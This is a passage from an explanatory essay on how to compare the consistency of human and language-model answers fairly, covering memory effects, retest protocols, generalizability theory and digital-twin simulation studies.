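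Personas are no more independent than other runs of one model. They share its parameters, so a thousand of them could all have a blind spot like that of LLaMA2-70B. They can be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it. But a researcher studying consistency could easily write 70 personas that always say A and 30 that always say B, and reproduce the opening example exactly. Each persona would be consistent because of the prompt and the model, so the result would not be evidence of whether the people being imitated ever change their answers.

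## Designs that make the comparison fairer

A person who judges forty similar cases in a row works under different conditions from a model that receives each case in an empty context. Researchers disagree about which of these differences a fair test should remove.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes his standard for a fair comparison from psychologists who study infants and animals. They distinguish competence (what a creature knows) from performance (what it does in a particular test). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They may therefore drop toys just because their hands are clumsy.

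Firestone wants researchers to equalise such constraints before they conclude that people and machines differ. One experiment limited the machines by passing images through a model of the human retina before they reached image-recognition systems. The distortions that made these systems mistake a cat for a dog also made the picture look more doglike to people. Researchers can also limit the people. Some systems confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to pick from such labels too, they agreed with the systems more often than chance. Constraints also matter when comparing consistency, because someone who would say "it depends" every time may switch between yes and no when a form allows only those answers.

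Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that researchers can easily treat human conditions as the standard without justifying them. In one study they discuss, people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people. Missing instructions or examples could also make a model look inconsistent, because it would have to work out the task anew in every run, while a person does so once.

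These positions are fairly close, since all three researchers are trying to find out what a person or model is able to do. Firestone accepts that identical conditions are sometimes impossible or undesirable, as when psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. Millière and Rathkopf also want people and models to face similar demands. In a preprint of their article, they accept human abilities as a starting point for research, as long as nobody treats those abilities as a requirement for models.

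Someone choosing between a lawyer and a legal research tool can reasonably test each as they will use it. The lawyer keeps files and remembers last month's advice, and the client pays for that memory too, so the tool should keep its saved notes, hidden instructions and default temperature. Suppose the lawyer would approve a borderline clause seven times in ten if they judged it afresh each time. Their flip rate, the chance that two answers differ, would be 42% without memory and 0% if they always looked up their earlier advice. The 0% is the right figure for a client who asks twice, while the 42% is right for a psychologist studying legal judgement, or for two clients who bring the same clause without the lawyer noticing the match.

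Which comparison is fair depends on its aim. To explain an ability, researchers should remove memory from both sides or give it to both. To decide whether to rely on people or models, they should leave memory in and copy the intervals and workload of the real job. The grammar experiment by Dentella and colleagues, which collected ten judgements of the same sentence in nine minutes, suits neither aim well.

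### What each remedy leaves behind

The simplest way to reduce the effect of memory on people's answers is to hide the repeated questions among many others. Memory mattered much less in the beauty experiment when people rated 75 photographs than when they rated one. But long sessions tire people, and an earlier question can influence someone who doesn't notice the repeat. Researchers can disguise a repeat further by changing the names and places in it, but then those changes may cause some of the flips. Some models in *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) gave identical outputs in 40 exact repeats, which the paper calls "code-stability" rather than reliability across alternate forms. If people got disguised versions and a model got exact repeats, the model would have the easier test.

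A longer gap between sessions helps people forget their earlier answers but also gives them time to change their minds. A gap of a few weeks, with a third session, is a reasonable compromise. A model doesn't need a gap, but when testing a product, spreading the runs over the same weeks is still useful because it shows how the provider's changes affect the answers.

Another option is to use items too plain to remember, such as a hundred lines whose lengths people estimate. Hardly anyone could recall their estimate for the forty-third line. However, similar items influence each other's ratings, as they did with the squashed ellipses, so the order matters more. The results also may not generalize far. How consistently someone judges the length of lines is weak evidence of how consistently they would answer questions about euthanasia, where they would probably remember their earlier answers.

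Researchers can show the model its earlier answers instead of weakening people's memory. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when it couldn't see them and none when it could. People remember some of their answers, so they fall somewhere between these conditions. If researchers showed Gemma its answer half the time, it would change about 6% of its answers. But nobody knows the right share. It is safer to report the results for both conditions, because a researcher who chose the share after seeing the human results could produce any figure from 0% to 12%.

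Giving people and models the same question versions in the same order removes differences in wording and in neighbouring questions. Each model run can follow the list that one participant received. If the whole list goes into a single conversation, however, the model has access to all its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for each session keeps the neighbouring questions but removes the answers from the previous session, much as a long gap between sessions is supposed to make people forget theirs.

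Finally, researchers can collect only as many answers from the model as each person gave, which matters for scores that depend on the number of answers. Matching the number of answers doesn't make a model's runs separate participants.

### One complete protocol

Suppose researchers want to compare how consistently people and models judge everyday disputes, such as whether a shop should refund a customer, while limiting the effect of memory as much as possible. They write 120 new cases, each with a yes-or-no question, and keep them off the internet. They word each case in two ways and have readers check that both versions mean the same thing.

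| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answerers | 240 | 20, from as many developers as possible |
| Main cases | 40 each, drawn at random from the 120 | All 120 |
| Wordings | 2 per case | 2 per case |
| Occasions | 3 sessions, four weeks apart | 10 fresh runs of each wording |
| Other cases | 40 per session | None in the fresh runs |
| Answers per answerer | 240 | 2,400 |

In the second session, people see half of their main cases in the original wording and half in the other wording. In the third, they see all of them in the original wording. If, after four weeks, they flip on 15% of the cases with the original wording and 19% of the reworded ones, rewording has added 4 percentage points to the flip rate. Comparing the first and third sessions gives the flip rate after eight weeks.

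Ten of the other cases in the second session repeat cases from the first with a decisive fact reversed, so a person or model that always says yes will be easy to spot. At the end of the last session, people say whether they remember their previous answers to ten of the main cases and try to repeat them. This step comes last because asking earlier would remind them of those answers.

Each model also works through ten participants' complete lists, with a new conversation for each session, which adds 2,400 answers. It then answers the 120 cases ten more times with an earlier answer visible, which adds 1,200. The researchers fix the scoring in advance and set the temperature, also in advance, to the provider's default. The models get the same instructions and practice cases as the people.

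People are harder to keep in a repeated study than models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, surveyed Americans twice, two weeks apart, and 1,052 of the 1,458 who finished the first round completed the second. If the same share returned each time, this protocol would have to start with about 460 people to end with 240. Those who dropped out of that survey had scored 7.4 out of 12 on comprehension checks, compared with 8.5 for those who returned. People who stay to the end are therefore probably more attentive than average, and perhaps more consistent.

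At the rates in that study, the 57,600 human answers would cost about $6,700, before bonuses and recruitment fees, and the 120,000 model answers would cost a few hundred dollars. Even so, the number of models would limit the precision of a general claim. Suppose true flip rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points among people and also among models. With 20 same-wording repeats per person and an average flip rate of 15%, the standard error is about 0.7 points for people and 1.8 points for models, however often each model is run. This design could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between people and models in general, or about 2 points between people and one named model on these cases.

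### Separating the sources of variation

The protocol covers some of the many possible combinations of answerer, item, wording and occasion. Some comparisons between combinations can be made only for models.

| What differs between two answers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answerer | Yes, as many as the budget allows | Yes, but many models are related |
| Only the item | Yes, until they tire | Yes |
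| Only the wording, with no memory | No | Yes |
| Nothing, with no memory | No | Yes, thousands of times |
| Only the occasion | Yes, a few times, with some memory and some real change | Yes, while the version remains available |
| Only whether the answerer can see its earlier answer | No | Yes |

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each of these sources contributes. Classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory splits the error by source, such as raters, tasks and occasions (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*).

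A simplified version works with pairs of answers. Imagine ratings from 1 to 7. Researchers take all pairs that differ in a given respect, square the differences, average them and halve the result, which gives a variance:

- Two people, same item, wording and session: 1.5
- One person, same item and wording, two sessions: 0.6
- One person, same item, two wordings, two sessions: 0.8

The within-person variation is 0.6, and rewording adds 0.2. Lasting differences between people account for 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, as long as the group as a whole doesn't shift between sessions. In practice, statistical software estimates all the parts at once. Researchers can estimate the same parts for the models and compare the 0.6 with the corresponding figure. This avoids mistaking disagreement between people for inconsistency within them.

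However, the method can't be used to distinguish an answer someone remembers giving from one that reflects a settled view. If memory lowered the variation between sessions from 0.9 to 0.6, the calculation would count the missing 0.3 as lasting differences between people.

A fair comparison also needs each rater to judge the same item more than once. Song and colleagues had two trained human raters and seven AI models score 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese, and found that the human raters were more reliable overall. But each rater scored each essay only once, so the study can't separate a model's own variation from one scoring to the next from its lasting disagreements with the other models. The result describes agreement between raters and doesn't show how consistently any one of them would score the same essay again.

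Once researchers have estimated the parts, they can predict how well other designs would work. With human raters, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes, this means asking how many raters, items and occasions a study can afford, while with models it is just a matter of how many requests to send. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, uses this formula:

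G = σ²(P) / [σ²(P) + σ²(PI)/n(I) + σ²(PM)/n(M) + σ²(e)/(n(I) × n(M))]

Here σ²(P) is the real variation between prompts, which the audit is meant to measure. σ²(PI) and σ²(PM) show how much the differences between prompts depend on the run and on the model, σ²(e) is the remaining error, and n(I) and n(M) are the numbers of runs and models. G is 1 for a perfect measurement. Suppose the four variances are 1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. One model with ten runs gives a G of 0.62, and raising the runs to 100 only brings it to 0.66. Ten models with ten runs each give 0.93. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that models grade, where extra questions can't remove the error from the choice of judges.

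### Human retest agreement as a yardstick

Researchers also use people's consistency to judge how well a model predicts them. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 participants for about two hours each. The participants then answered 177 questions from the US General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's interview and had it answer the same questions as that person. GPT-4o matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is the 85% mentioned earlier for digital twins.

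The score depends heavily on how memory and changes of mind affect the human retest. Without memory of their first answers, people might have repeated only 75% of them, and the score would then be 69% divided by 75%, or 0.92, with the same model answers. If nobody had changed their mind, people might have repeated 86%, and the score would be 0.80.

A check by Park and colleagues suggests that memory may well be the bigger problem here. They compared 131 of their questions with earlier surveys in which the same people had answered three times, two years apart, which makes it possible to separate reliability from real change. A retest correlation shouldn't exceed the reliability, but it did for 108 of the questions. On average, the retest correlation was 0.81 and the reliability was 0.73. They mention memory and the online format as possible reasons, and call their retest "a generous estimate"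 of how predictable an answer is.

Converting these correlations into agreement gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a yes-or-no question splits people evenly and their answers reflect an underlying opinion that follows a bell curve, a correlation of r between two rounds gives:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.81 gives 80% agreement, and 0.73 gives 76%, so the 75% in the example is quite plausible, though some of the gap may come from differences between the surveys.

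The score can exceed 1. Someone who says yes with probability 0.7 on each occasion repeats their answer 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time, so it scores 0.70/0.58, or 1.21. GPT-4o scored 1.05 on whether the participant's mother had worked while they were growing up, a question the interviewer had also asked.

A model that knows nothing about the individual can still score well above 0. In a revised version from 2026, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped 27 questions that nearly repeated the interview. On 132 of the remaining questions, giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 57.2% of answers, while people matched 78.8% of their own answers when retested. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.73. Simulations based on the interviews matched 68.2%, a score of 0.87, which is only about halfway between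 the most common answer and the retest.

The revised version no longer uses the ratio as its main result. It reports that simulations matched 69.4% of people's answers when given only the interview, and 72.8% when also given the person's other survey answers. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when retested. This is better because readers can see the simulation and retest figures separately and allow for memory themselves.

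A fair comparison also depends on how each study defines agreement. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins, reports a human retest accuracy of 81.72%, almost the same as the 81.25% reported by Park and colleagues. But it gives partial credit for numerical answers that are close. On a seven-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, answering 4 and then 5 would count as 83% accurate, whereas Park and colleagues' survey measure would count it as a miss.

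Park and colleagues also compared consistency directly, by running the interview simulations of 200 participants twice. Opus 5.5 was far more consistent than the participants. It repeated 96% of its survey answers, while they repeated 80% of theirs, and on personality questions the figures were 92% and 58%. In a similar test with 100 participants, GPT-4o was slightly less consistent than the people, repeating 79% of its survey answers while they repeated 81% of theirs.

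This design gets a lot right, since it pairs each person with one simulation and uses the same questions and the same number of answers. But the people had two weeks in which to forget or change their minds, while the model was given the full interview both times. A person would need to reread their own two-hour interview before each session to be in the same position. The 96% therefore applies to a model that has a detailed, unchanging account of the person it is imitating, and Opus 5.5 might be less consistent without one.

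A steadier model can also seem to know people better than it does. To correct for this, Park and colleagues divided the correlation between people's answers and the simulations' answers by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of people × reliability of model)

On questions with ordered answers, the correlation with people's answers was 0.57 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-4o. After correcting for inconsistent answers, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.65, so nearly all of Opus 5.5's lead on this measure came from its steadier answers. Memory also affects this method, because people who remember their earlier answers appear more consistent. The correction for Opus 5.5 used a human reliability of 0.76. If reliability would have been 0.68 without memory, the corrected correlation would be 0.69.
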